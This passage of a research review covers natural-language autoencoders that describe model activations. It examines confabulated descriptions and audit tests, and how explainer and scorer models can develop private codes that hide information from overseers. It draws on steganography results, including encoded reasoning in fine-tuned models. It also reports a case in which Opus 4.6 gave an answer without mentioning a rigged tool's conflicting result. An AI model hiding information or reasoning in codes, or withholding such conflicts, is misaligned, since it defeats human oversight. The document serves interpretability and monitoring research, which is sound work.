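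The deletion test compares a claim with saying nothing, whereas training compares it with the other things the verbalizer might write, and the verbalizer may not be able to write the truth. Suppose a text names the Korean king Jungjong, and its activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the text names a king. The second is 0.2 if the king is Jungjong and −0.2 if he is Sejong, so the activation is (1, 0.2). Suppose also that the reconstructor responds more strongly to a king's name than to a general statement about kings.

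| Description | True? | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The text names a Korean king" | Yes | (0.6, 0) | 0.20 |
| "The text names King Jungjong" | Yes | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.01 |
| "The text names King Sejong" | No | (0.9, −0.2) | 0.17 |

The right name has the lowest error, but a verbalizer that can't read the small second number must either guess a name or make the general statement. Guessing gives an average error of 0.09, less than half that of the general statement, and even the wrong name has a lower error than the general statement. Training therefore teaches the verbalizer to name a king every time, although half of the names are false. Replacing either name with the general statement would make reconstruction worse, and more so for the right name, as in Anthropic's deletion test.

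The example depends on the reconstructor responding more strongly to names than to general statements. If the reconstructor produced (0.9, 0) from the general statement, the error would be 0.05, which is better than guessing. A false detail raises the score when specific wording brings the reconstructor's output closer to the activation than accurate general wording does.

### More information and more errors

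Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs with Anthropic's published method on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to judge three things separately:

- *Assertion risk* is the share of checkable claims that the source text contradicts or doesn't support.
- *Writing defects* are unclear wording, self-contradiction and needless repetition, which the judge counts without seeing the source text.
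- *Usefulness* is how well the judge answers questions when it has only the description.

The descriptions became more useful. In the strictest test, the researchers paired texts with similar wording but opposite answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked the judge who lent the book and gave it either the right text's description or the other text's. The score is the log-probability of the correct answer with the right description minus its log-probability with the other one. It rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates.

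Most of this increase came from the other text's description lowering the probability of the correct answer. Some of that is expected, since the other text supports the opposite answer. But the judge starts at 50%, so the right description can add at most 0.69 nats, while the wrong one can subtract any amount. The right description's contribution grew from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49 nats, raising the typical probability of the correct answer from 60–67% to 68–82%. This improvement is real but smaller than the total suggests.

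As FVE rose, so did what Lek and colleagues call a confabulation index. The correlations were 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. This seems to contradict Anthropic's flat rate of false claims, but the index also includes the quality of the writing:

index = ½ × (assertion risk / its starting value + writing defects / their starting value)

Late in training, descriptions had 0.71 to 1.00 more writing defects than at the start, and the selected final versions had 1.4 to 1.6 each, so the number of defects had roughly doubled. Assertion risk rose by less than a fifth, or at most 11 percentage points, to about 80%. Most of the rise in the index must therefore come from worse writing, which Anthropic's team saw too. The correlations are also weak evidence that reconstruction causes the errors, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be correlated.

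A smaller disagreement remains about whether the share of false claims stays flat or rises by several points. Differences between the target models may explain it. When Lek and colleagues applied their checks to four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models, assertion risk was 93% for Qwen2.5-7B and 83% for Gemma-3-12B, but 76% for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Larger models seem to produce more accurate descriptions, and Opus 4.6 is presumably much larger than any of these. Another possible cause is the starting summaries, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for Anthropic and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote for Lek and colleagues. The judges may also have applied different standards. Nobody has run the same judge on both sets of NLAs throughout training, so these possible causes remain untested.

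Explanations can apparently be written clearly without making reconstruction worse. Anthropic's training computes the reward from the logarithm of the reconstruction error. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training but made the writing much clearer at the same FVE.

### Carthage and the false start

Zhang and Turner changed the descriptions used for the warm start to see which features would survive training. They used Anthropic's code and Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. In one experiment, they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every starting description. The verbalizer reliably copied the sentence after the warm start, but joint training removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, about 12% of the run.

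This is the expected effect of an information score on a sentence that never varies, especially when the sentence takes up part of a 150-token limit. Zhang and Turner then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the content, for example by comparing things to its merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, two of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, neither with affection, and one of those was referring to Carthage College.

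Falsehoods were much harder to remove than irrelevant praise. The NLA that started from deliberately bad guesses ended with almost the same FVE as the ordinary one, even though less than 1% of its claims were plausible. Claude Opus 4.8 judged plausibility on 1,000 new texts. It was told to give generous partial credit and skip claims it couldn't check, so harsh judging doesn't explain the low plausibility. The ordinary NLA's claims also became less plausible during training, and the drop was much steeper than in the NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained.

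Zhang and Turner offer two hypotheses for how such false descriptions can support good reconstruction. One is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction quality. Claude's false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. For an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, Claude invented an origin in Portuguese fishing villages but correctly gave the last word as "wheat". Earlier work had found that removing the paragraph about the last token ruined reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs had little effect. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA whose starting descriptions contained only that last paragraph, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. This fits Bazzani and Mossing's finding that the last 12 tokens of a text are enough for an FVE of 0.64.

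The other hypothesis is that the false statements carry information. Claude invents different falsehoods for different texts, so the reconstructor could learn which falsehoods go with which subjects, and might pick up patterns that a person wouldn't notice. Both hypotheses could be true. If a few true words carry the information, someone could learn to read those and ignore the rest. But a reader would need to know how each type of false claim relates to the text if the falsehoods carry it. The results for the last paragraph support the first hypothesis, and nobody has directly tested the second.

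### Picking the true account from a line-up

A description full of false details might still help someone choose between possible accounts of a conversation. Denamganaï tested this with the released NLAs for two models, using 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims, for instance from "reality-shifting" to "time-traveling". Denamganaï kept a false version only if none of its new words appeared in the conversation and a judge who had read the conversation preferred the true account.

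The score is the share of rivals that a reader ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. A reader might still do better than that without evidence, because the rivals are all edits of the true account and may share telltale features. Denamganaï therefore measured a *floor*, the reader's score with evidence from the wrong conversation, and reported

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

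The table shows results for Qwen. "Right conversation" is the score when the alternatives are true accounts of other conversations. In the last column, a paraphrase replaces the true account, so a reader can't succeed by recognising its original wording.

| Reader and evidence | Right conversation | Close rivals: score | Floor | Gain | Gain with paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
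| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, description | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The NLA's own reconstructor, description | 0.786 | 0.526 | 0.424 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe, activation | 0.857 | 0.658 | 0.586 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The descriptions identified the right conversation but gave little help in telling the true account from close rivals. DeepSeek gained more from Gemma's descriptions, about 25%, but this was still only a quarter of what it gained from the transcript. An activation oracle's answer to a general request gave a gain of 19%, and a list of the words that the activation most directly favours gave at most 7%. The NLA was therefore no worse than the available alternatives.

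The transcript scored nearly perfectly partly because a judge who read it had already removed any rivals that the judge found convincing. Each description covered a single activation near the end of a conversation, and that activation may not have contained the detail that distinguished the rivals. The probe's poor result is consistent with this. The experiment therefore shows that a reader can't rely on one description for such details, but it doesn't show that the verbalizer had the information and left it out.

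### Whether a hint caused the answer

In a second experiment, Denamganaï tested whether a hint caused the model's answer, which a reader can't determine from the transcript. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question without a hint. If the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favours D and the model switches to D, the hint caused the answer. If the professor favours B and the model still answers B, the hint made no difference. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the matching answer, so the reader could only distinguish the cases by seeing the run without a hint, which isn't shown.

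Each reader had to choose between an account in which the hint caused the answer and one in which it didn't. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others often pointed to the right one. A reader who knew the subject could therefore have guessed well without any information about the model, so Denamganaï also scored the readers on questions where every hint was wrong.

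No reader of the descriptions gained more than 8% on any set of questions. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer would follow. Yet a linear probe trained on the activations could often tell the cases apart. Its AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen on two sets of questions, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. The probe for Qwen reached 0.84 on a small set where the model's own answer was also wrong, so it could not have used knowledge of the right answers as a shortcut.

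This is stronger evidence than the line-ups provided that the verbalizer leaves out information an auditor would want, because the probe found that information in the same activations. But it covers only one kind of fact at one position in the text, in answers given without a reasoning trace. A description of another token might have mentioned the hint.

### Which audits improve with training

Bazzani and Mossing built a similar test for Qwen3-8B. Qwen is given 30 questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. The hint influenced Qwen if it chooses the marked option but answers correctly without the square, and didn't if it gives the same wrong answer both times. Claude Opus 4.8 reads a description of the activation at the last square and estimates how likely it is that the hint had an influence. Scores on this test improved in the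 first 100 training steps and then stayed flat, while scores for naming a book's period and a plausible method behind a math answer declined. Scores for revealing a secret word or an idea injected into the activations kept improving for most of the run.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons a description might lack useful information: the activation may not contain it, reconstruction may not reward it, or the verbalizer may not have learned to report it yet. For hints, they favour the first, because none of their changes to the NLA helped and other researchers found that several such tools couldn't improve predictions of how a model would respond to an edited prompt. Denamganaï's probe suggests that the activation does contain the information, at least in some models and at the point of answering. The declining scores fit the second reason, and the secret words fit the third.

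They then changed the NLA so that the verbalizer received activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a learned weighted average of activations at earlier tokens. The reconstructor still rebuilt only one layer. For the last 50 training steps, Opus also scored each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy, giving almost no credit for vague statements such as "this is a text about a topic". Together, these changes improved results on most of the evaluations, though not those on hints or a blog author's age. The accuracy phase made the checkable claims much more accurate, and the only clear loss was in detecting injected ideas.

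Rewarding accuracy throughout training worked less well because it made explanations vague. For example, one source text announces a university event run by a Korean language program, with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The standard NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy throughout called it an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is true but would fit thousands of other texts. By contrast, the brief accuracy phase raised the vagueness score only from 3.2 to 3.6.

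Another change reduces the compute NLAs need on long transcripts by describing the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations at once. Whether averaging helps depends on how widely the model spreads the information. When a broken tool led Qwen to invent a licence status or a citation, activations throughout the invented passage carried signs of the invention, and some descriptions used phrases such as "mock license records". Averaging over the passage made these signs easier to find, but averaging made secret words harder to find because they appeared mostly at the start of the model's turn.

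### Rewarding more than the average activation

Lek and colleagues propose a different remedy, Flow-NLA, which changes the reconstruction reward itself. A standard reconstructor returns one vector of length one. If several activations fit a description, its best choice is to point in the direction of their average, and the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2 × length of the average activation that fits the description

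This leads to the limitation in the earlier battery voltage example. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The average is (0, 0), so the lowest possible error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left also average to (0, 0). The error is still 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for cutting the possibilities from four to two.

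Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor has to estimate the noise. Suppose the true activation points right, and the noisy copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5). In the paper's example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each direction. Without a description, right has a probability of about 51% and up about 44%, so the best estimate of the activation is (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, which changes the best estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces the error to 0.008.

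With almost no noise, the copy already reveals the activation and the description adds nothing. With almost nothing but noise, only the average matters again. Flow-NLA therefore combines many noise levels:

reward = −½ × integral from λ = −8 to 8 of (average squared error in predicting the noise) dλ

Here λ is the logarithm of the signal's strength relative to the noise. This reward is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the description, up to a constant that is the same for every description of that activation. In the example, the reward for "horizontal" is now about 0.69 nats, which is exactly the information gained by narrowing four equally likely directions to two.

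The table compares final versions of the NLAs. Classification accuracy measures how well a judge can answer questions about the source text from the description alone. Coverage is the share of the description taken up by false or unsupported claims.

| Model | NLA | Classification accuracy | Assertion risk | Coverage | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 1.63 |
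| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 54.7% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 44.2% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 33.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 41.5% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 38.9% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept most of the usefulness with fewer false claims and better writing, although it was slightly worse on the paired texts for Qwen and Gemma. It mainly prevented deterioration, since assertion risk stayed near or below its level after the warm start. Between 61% and 73% of the checkable claims were still false or unsupported.

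The reason Flow-NLA helped is less clear. The four-direction example explains how it rewards information that the standard method misses, but gives no reason for a true claim to score better than an equally informative false one. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording. Flow-NLA also used a slowly updated average of the reconstructor's weights for scoring, while the standard NLA used the current weights, so the new reward may not have caused all of the improvement.

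### Using descriptions that are partly false

A false detail in an NLA's description can be good evidence of the type of text or thought behind an activation. If a description mentions "Kristopher Ellis", that is a reason to think the text reveals a real name, but not that the name is Ellis. Such evidence is less helpful when the auditor's question depends on the detail. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal components supported this.

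The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Opus had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive the user. That interpretation is reasonable, but "noticed a mismatch" and "decided to hide a mismatch" are the kind of similar explanations that readers in Denamganaï's line-ups struggled to tell apart. The analysis of internal components showed where the answer came from, but not whether Opus intended to deceive the user.

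Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to themes and to claims that recur across tokens. Their results support this practice for claims about the text. The practice is less certain for claims about the model's thinking, because one verbalizer writes all the descriptions and could repeat a mistaken interpretation at every token.

Another approach is to learn what the descriptions indicate without taking them literally. In their hint test, Bazzani and Mossing gave Opus 48 other descriptions, each labeled with whether the hint had influenced Qwen. From such examples, a reader can learn which phrases tend to accompany an influenced answer, even if the phrases are false as statements about the text. This requires cases where the truth is known. Auditors can create such cases for a hint by running the model without it, but they can't do so for a hidden goal they haven't discovered.

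## Whether explainer and scorer develop a private code

At every training step, the reconstructor receives descriptions together with the activations they came from, so it can learn what a phrase indicates even if the phrase is false or isn't English. A human reader usually lacks these labelled examples. The verbalizer's reward depends only on what the reconstructor can recover, so the reward can rise even if the two models come to use words in a way that nobody else understands. The relabelling proof shows that a reconstruction score can't detect such a code, but it doesn't show whether training produces one.

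### How two synonyms can become a signal

Suppose an activation is a single number, 1 if the user is impatient and −1 if relaxed, and both are equally common. The verbalizer always calls the conversation either "brisk" or "quick", which mean the same to a person. By chance, it writes "brisk" for 55% of impatient users and 45% of relaxed ones. The reconstructor is trained to minimise squared error, so it learns to return 0.1 for "brisk" and −0.1 for "quick".

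This small difference starts a feedback loop. For an impatient user, "brisk" gives a squared error of 0.81 and "quick" gives 1.21, so training makes "brisk" more likely. The reconstructor then learns to respond more strongly to each word, which widens the difference in reward. If the loop runs to its end, "brisk" always marks an impatient user and the error is zero, but a person still learns nothing from the choice of word.

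Neither model has to plan this. If the scorer were fixed and treated the two words alike, they would always earn the same reward, so the loop couldn't start. An explainer might still find words that a fixed scorer misreads, but it couldn't change how the scorer interprets them.

Training also keeps pushing the verbalizer toward such signals, because a readable description conveys only part of the information in an activation's thousands of numbers. Conveying more of the rest through word choice, word order or punctuation increases the reward.

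### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN, an image-translation system, provided an early demonstration of a private code. One of its networks turns aerial photographs into maps, and another turns the maps back into photographs. Training rewards maps that look real and penalizes differences between the original photograph and the rebuilt one. A map can't openly show everything in a photograph, since photographs with different roof colours or trees would have the same map.

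In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) noticed that photographs rebuilt from the maps were nearly identical to the originals. In one case, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became plain grey on the map, yet the dots reappeared in the rebuilt photograph. When the researchers increased the map's contrast, they found faint, fine-grained variation in areas that had looked blank.

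They then tested how much the second network relied on this variation. Adding fine noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice, changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards some detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise did little harm, which suggests that most of the information was in the fine variation rather than in the map's visible shapes.

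The second network had also learned to respond to faint signals in the maps it received. Chu and colleagues could make it produce whatever photograph they chose by adding such a signal to almost any map, and the signal they needed became weaker as training went on.

CycleGAN learned to hide a signal in its maps without being rewarded for secrecy, because the maps had to look realistic and also let it rebuild the photographs. NLA training combines similar pressures, since the KL penalty favours ordinary-looking text while the reconstruction reward favours detail. Codes should be harder to learn in text, because a changed word is visible and the verbalizer receives only one score for a whole description, whereas CycleGAN's training could calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the result. But a code would still earn a reward if it formed.

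### Garbled text in early NLAs

Some private codes look like gibberish, while others use ordinary words with shifted meanings. Some early NLA runs without a warm start produced gibberish that the reconstructor could still use, since FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues haven't seen the problem since adding the warm start, but they think enough optimization pressure would probably produce a private code.

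To look for less obvious codes, they tested how well the reconstructor could use rewritten descriptions. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. If the verbalizer had hidden much information in exact wording or order, these changes should have removed it.

Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially: removing contradictory claims and shortening the description to two or three sentences. The loss may have grown late in training. The team points out that these rewrites remove information, so the results aren't clear evidence of a code. That is reasonable, but it implies that the contradictory claims were useful to the reconstructor, even though a person may not be able to tell what they convey.

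Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran similar tests on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstruction score is a cosine similarity, rescaled so that a mismatched activation scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The original descriptions scored 0.84.

| Change to the description | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
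| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Shuffle all the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

This is the pattern to expect if the reconstructor relies on the words' normal meanings. However, these tests are much better at detecting codes in wording or layout than shifts in meaning. For example, a paraphraser might replace "market" with "bazaar" in a false statement. If the reconstructor has learned to treat "market" as a sign of something else, it may treat "bazaar" the same way.

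### Ordinary words with shifted meanings

To study false wording directly, Dingeto trained small language models on stories written from templates, so every fact was known. In one template, each story names a character, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA described an activation recorded between the third and fourth details, so the activation could not contain the last two. Dingeto then replaced one detail of the description at a time and measured how far the reconstruction score fell.

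The table shows the result for one story. The NLA described it as "A story about Mia at the market carrying a mirror", in which she then paints and finds a shell.

| Detail in the description | Detail in the story | Fall in score when replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Market | Forest | 0.10 |
| Mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| Paint | Juggle | 0.14 |
| Shell | Bead | 0.00 |

The description scored 0.94 and reads like a normal summary, but its reconstruction depended on three false details and hardly at all on the only true one. The story hadn't yet mentioned an activity, so "paint" can't simply be the verbalizer's misreading of one from the activation. The reconstructor must have been using the word as a sign of something else.

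All five standard training runs, across two kinds of story, developed codes like this. Each NLA had started with supervised training on correct descriptions, but this didn't prevent the codes. Dingeto confirmed that the codes were private by giving the descriptions to a separately trained reconstructor. For the kinds of detail that carried codes, the share that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True details still affected the new reconstructor's output, so the drop wasn't simply because it was worse at using descriptions.

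The templates probably make codes easier to form than in a full-sized NLA. Every description has to name five details, including two that the activation can't contain, so there are always spare words to carry a signal. In the Qwen NLA, by contrast, replacing a specific claim noticeably changed the reconstruction for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims Dingeto tested. This test misses many claims that matter, so the true share is higher. Still, the result doesn't support one of Zhang and Turner's hypotheses, which would suggest that individual false details carry most of the information. The test could also miss a code spread across many claims.

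An NLA for Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text, behaved more like the story models. About 48% of the words that Dingeto checked in its descriptions affected the reconstruction, but only 6% were true of the text. So at least 42% of the checked words were false but still affected the reconstruction.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the NLA. It trains the target to keep chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. NLAs trained on the altered story models stated these facts correctly almost every time, and none of the five runs developed a code. On Pythia, the share of true words rose to 44%, but the reconstructor still relied on many false ones. The improvement makes sense if codes form partly because the verbalizer can't read the facts it has to name. However, someone must choose the facts in advance, so the method offers little help with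 a hidden goal that nobody has thought to look for.

### Swapping the reconstructor

Denamganaï looked for private codes in the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using the line-ups of true and false accounts described earlier. In this test, a reconstructor converts the NLA's description and each account into vectors, and the account closest to the description is selected. Denamganaï ran the test with each NLA's own reconstructor and then with the other NLA's, which had never trained with that verbalizer. If a verbalizer and its own reconstructor shared a code, that reconstructor should pick the true account more often than the other one does.

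Qwen's explainer and scorer did not develop a private code. Qwen's reconstructor gained 0.3 percentage points less from the descriptions than Gemma's did, with a 95% interval from 7.4 points less to 6.8 points more. When a paraphrase replaced the true account, the difference was 5.3 points in the same direction, which was also not statistically significant. Qwen's reconstructor was also worse than Gemma's at identifying which conversation a paraphrased account described.

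For Gemma, the original reconstructor gained 12.2 points more than Qwen's did, which suggests that the explainer and reconstructor share some conventions that an outside model doesn't pick up. But with paraphrased accounts it gained 18 points less, and Denamganaï can't explain the reversal.

This test can miss a consistent swap of meanings. If a pair has swapped "believes" and "doubts", its reconstructor will reverse them in the candidate accounts too, so it will match a description that wrongly contains "doubts" to the false account with the same word. An outside reconstructor, reading the words normally, will choose the same false account, so the comparison will show no difference. Widespread swaps would push both reconstructors below the scores they get with descriptions of unrelated conversations. For Qwen, both scored above that level with the original accounts, which is evidence against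 large-scale swapping but does not rule out a few swapped words.

### Measuring a code by who can use it

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose a more general measure. *Steganography* means hiding a message in something that looks innocent. Their *steganographic gap* compares how much a text helps its intended reader with how much it helps an outsider:

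gap = (intended reader's score with the text − score without it) − (outsider's score with the text − score without it)

normalised gap = gap / intended reader's improvement

Suppose a car has one of two equally common faults, and a mechanic writes a note about it. One reader is a colleague who has learned the writer's habits, and the other is a mechanic from another garage who takes the note at face value. Without the note, each would guess the fault correctly 50% of the time.

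| What the mechanic writes | Colleague's accuracy | Outsider's accuracy | Gap (points) | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the headlights are dim or bright | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| The name of the fault | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| "Both faults are equally common here", only on cars with a failed starter | 95% | 50% | 45 | 1 |
| "Battery" for a failed starter and "starter" for a flat battery | 95% | 5% | 90 | 2 |

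Naming the fault is leakage but not a private code, because everyone can read it, so the gap is zero. The last two rows distinguish a note the outsider can't use from one that misleads the outsider. The formal definition treats them alike because it assumes that each reader makes the best possible use of the text. An outsider who knew to ignore the swapped notes would still be right 50% of the time, so the gap would be 45 points. The 90-point gap includes the harm to an outsider who believes them.

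The gap can be positive without a code if the outsider simply knows less. If the car's owner knows little about cars, an honest note about the headlights might raise the owner's accuracy only to 55%, leaving a gap of 25 points and a normalised gap of 0.83. Anwar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several outsiders, because a gap that remains with highly capable readers is better evidence of hidden information.

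The outsider can also be too similar to the intended reader. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write encoded reasoning. The gaps were smaller for outsiders based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, possibly because related models share associations that help them decode the text. A model closely related to the explainer could therefore understand a code that a person would miss.

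The result also depends on the question readers have to answer. In another experiment, the team encoded parts of reasoning traces. The gap was close to zero when readers had to predict the answer, but large when they had to say whether the trace mentioned being evaluated. An NLA could likewise convey the topic of a conversation in plain English while using a code for the model's attitude towards the user. Measuring the gap for attitude requires cases where the attitude is known.

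Some hidden signals can be read by any capable reader. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them using only the summaries. The model learned to signal the decision through a summary's tone, but an untrained copy could predict the decision equally well, with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. They add that in the study they adapted, by Farquhar and colleagues, much longer training led the model to replace tone with a code that an untrained model couldn't read as well. This supports Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' expectation that text may not stay readable under unlimited training.

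*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that models readily learn to pass on a hidden message but find it much harder to reason in hidden form, although some managed it on a task that made hiding information easy. An explainer that already has the target, such as a verbalizer that receives the activation, needs only the easier skill. A model that has to work out a hard answer in its trace would need to reason in code. Private codes are therefore a more immediate concern for NLAs than for likelihood rewards on difficult problems. But the models in this study had instructions, examples or rewards that favoured hiding information, while NLA training rewards a code only when it improves reconstruction.

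### What each safeguard can prevent

The warm start and KL penalty discourage gibberish much more than they discourage giving ordinary words new meanings. Suppose the warm-started verbalizer would write a particular garbled token once in a million times. Always writing it for one kind of activation would add 13.8 nats to the KL divergence. If the verbalizer would instead name any of twelve places with equal probability, always choosing the same one would add only 2.5 nats. With the coefficient of 0.01 that Bazzani and Mossing used, these choices would reduce the reward by 0.14 and 0.025.

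Even a short description has room for a code. If a description contains 30 places where either of two words would do, those choices alone can distinguish about a billion activations. A tighter limit could strengthen the incentive to use a code, because it leaves less room to state details openly. Chu and colleagues proposed giving CycleGAN more room by adding an image channel that could carry the details a map doesn't show.

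If every description were paraphrased before reaching the reconstructor, the verbalizer would gain little from choosing between "brisk" and "quick". But an accurate paraphrase preserves false claims and any signal that depends on their meaning. Anwar and colleagues warn that a lower score after paraphrasing doesn't prove there was a code, since the paraphraser may have removed real content. They trained a paraphraser to reduce the steganographic gap without changing the intended reader's answers. It made encoded traces much more useful to an outsider, while a paraphraser trained without the gap in its reward did not.

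Testing the text on held-out readers is the most direct check for a private code, because it measures whether anyone outside the explainer-scorer pair can use the text. Dingeto used a separate reconstructor and found codes in descriptions that looked normal and scored well. Viteri and colleagues trained a model with likelihood rewards, and its traces also helped other models, which is evidence against a code that only one model could read.

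However, a held-out reader can share the explainer's conventions without having trained with it. Anthropic used the same general method to train both of the NLAs that Denamganaï compared, so swapping their reconstructors wouldn't reveal a convention that both had learned. When the aim is to keep reasoning understandable to human overseers, Anwar and colleagues suggest using people as the outside readers, or models that approximate human understanding. The outside readers in their experiments and Denamganaï's were all language models or parts of them.

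## Whether a stronger or independent scorer prevents exploitation

The decomposition of the score suggests that a better language model would reduce only some of the artifacts described so far. Many of them depend on the scorer's mistakes, which shrink as the scorer improves, but a better scorer still rewards a bare answer.

A scorer of any capability can be *frozen*, with its weights fixed, or *co-trained*, so that it keeps learning from the explainer's text. Researchers can also check the explanations with a held-out reader, whose predictions never enter the reward.

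### Training traces to help a simulator

A *simulator* is a scorer that predicts another model's behaviour. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use one to train models to state what influenced their answers. They take a question with two options and add a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours B. The model writes a reasoning trace and answers. A frozen simulator reads all of this and predicts what the model would answer without the cue. The researchers then run the model without the cue to check the prediction.

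A trace succeeds if the simulator's prediction is right. If the trace fails, an untrained copy of the model tries up to ten times to rewrite it to state the cue's influence. Training then makes successful traces more likely and failed ones less likely. It gives extra weight to traces that change the prediction the simulator would have made from the answer alone.

The main experiments trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with Qwen3-235B as the simulator. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator at first detected 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer. After training it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts combine the two kinds of accuracy in a single measure:

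G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

The G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. Predictions made without the trace barely changed, so the improvement came from the traces. In one example, the model works out that A is the better answer to a legal question, then writes that it will defer to the professor and choose B.

When there are only two options, that admission reveals the answer the simulator has to predict. This is a form of leakage, but it leaks a fact that an overseer wants to know. The model also can't raise its reward by inventing an influence, because the researchers check the simulator's prediction against the model's answer without the cue. However, the model gets the same reward whether it reports why it deferred or correctly guesses that it would otherwise have answered differently.

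The gains were much smaller when a language model wrote the second question, for instance by changing "most" to "least". On two datasets, the trace's contribution to the simulator's accuracy rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. On two others, the simulator improved because the model's answers became more predictable, not because the traces helped more. Hase and Potts suggest that a model can't explain the right thing without knowing what will change. When they put the cue in the second question instead of the first, the model had to guess which cue to discuss. Training also did little for cues that argued against an option, raising the G-mean only from 53% to 57%.

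Reinforcement learning without rewriting took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean that rewriting reached in two. It also generalised less well to new cues, and the average trace grew from 137 to 187 words. In the main results, the simulator that supplied the reward was also used to measure improvement, so part of the gain could be specific to that simulator. But the published traces describe the cue's influence in ordinary English, so a private code probably doesn't explain the gain.

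### Self-CTRL and an outside reader

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for a rule describing how it handles a category of requests, such as those that elicit hate speech, and separately had it respond to a request in that category. The same model then acted as a jury, with jurors taking different ethical outlooks, and scored whether the response followed the rule. Some runs trained the model's rule-writing, some its responses, and some both.

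Without safeguards, the rules often became just "be safe", which fits almost any response if Llama decides what counts as safe. To prevent this, the team asked for specific conditions, used jurors who would disagree about vague rules, and added other rewards and penalties. The training requests also have to include some that the model refuses. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly every request, so a vague rule could score as well as a precise one.

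Gemini 2.5 Flash, the held-out reader, predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, both when shown the model's rule and when not. Pres and colleagues report the accuracy gain from the rule as a share of the largest possible gain, much as Denamganaï did for the line-ups.

Training the rules raised this gain from −0.09 to 0.81. In another test, Gemini used each rule to write a request that the model should refuse. The model refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% after. Since Gemini was not used in the training, this is good evidence that the rules became more informative to other readers.

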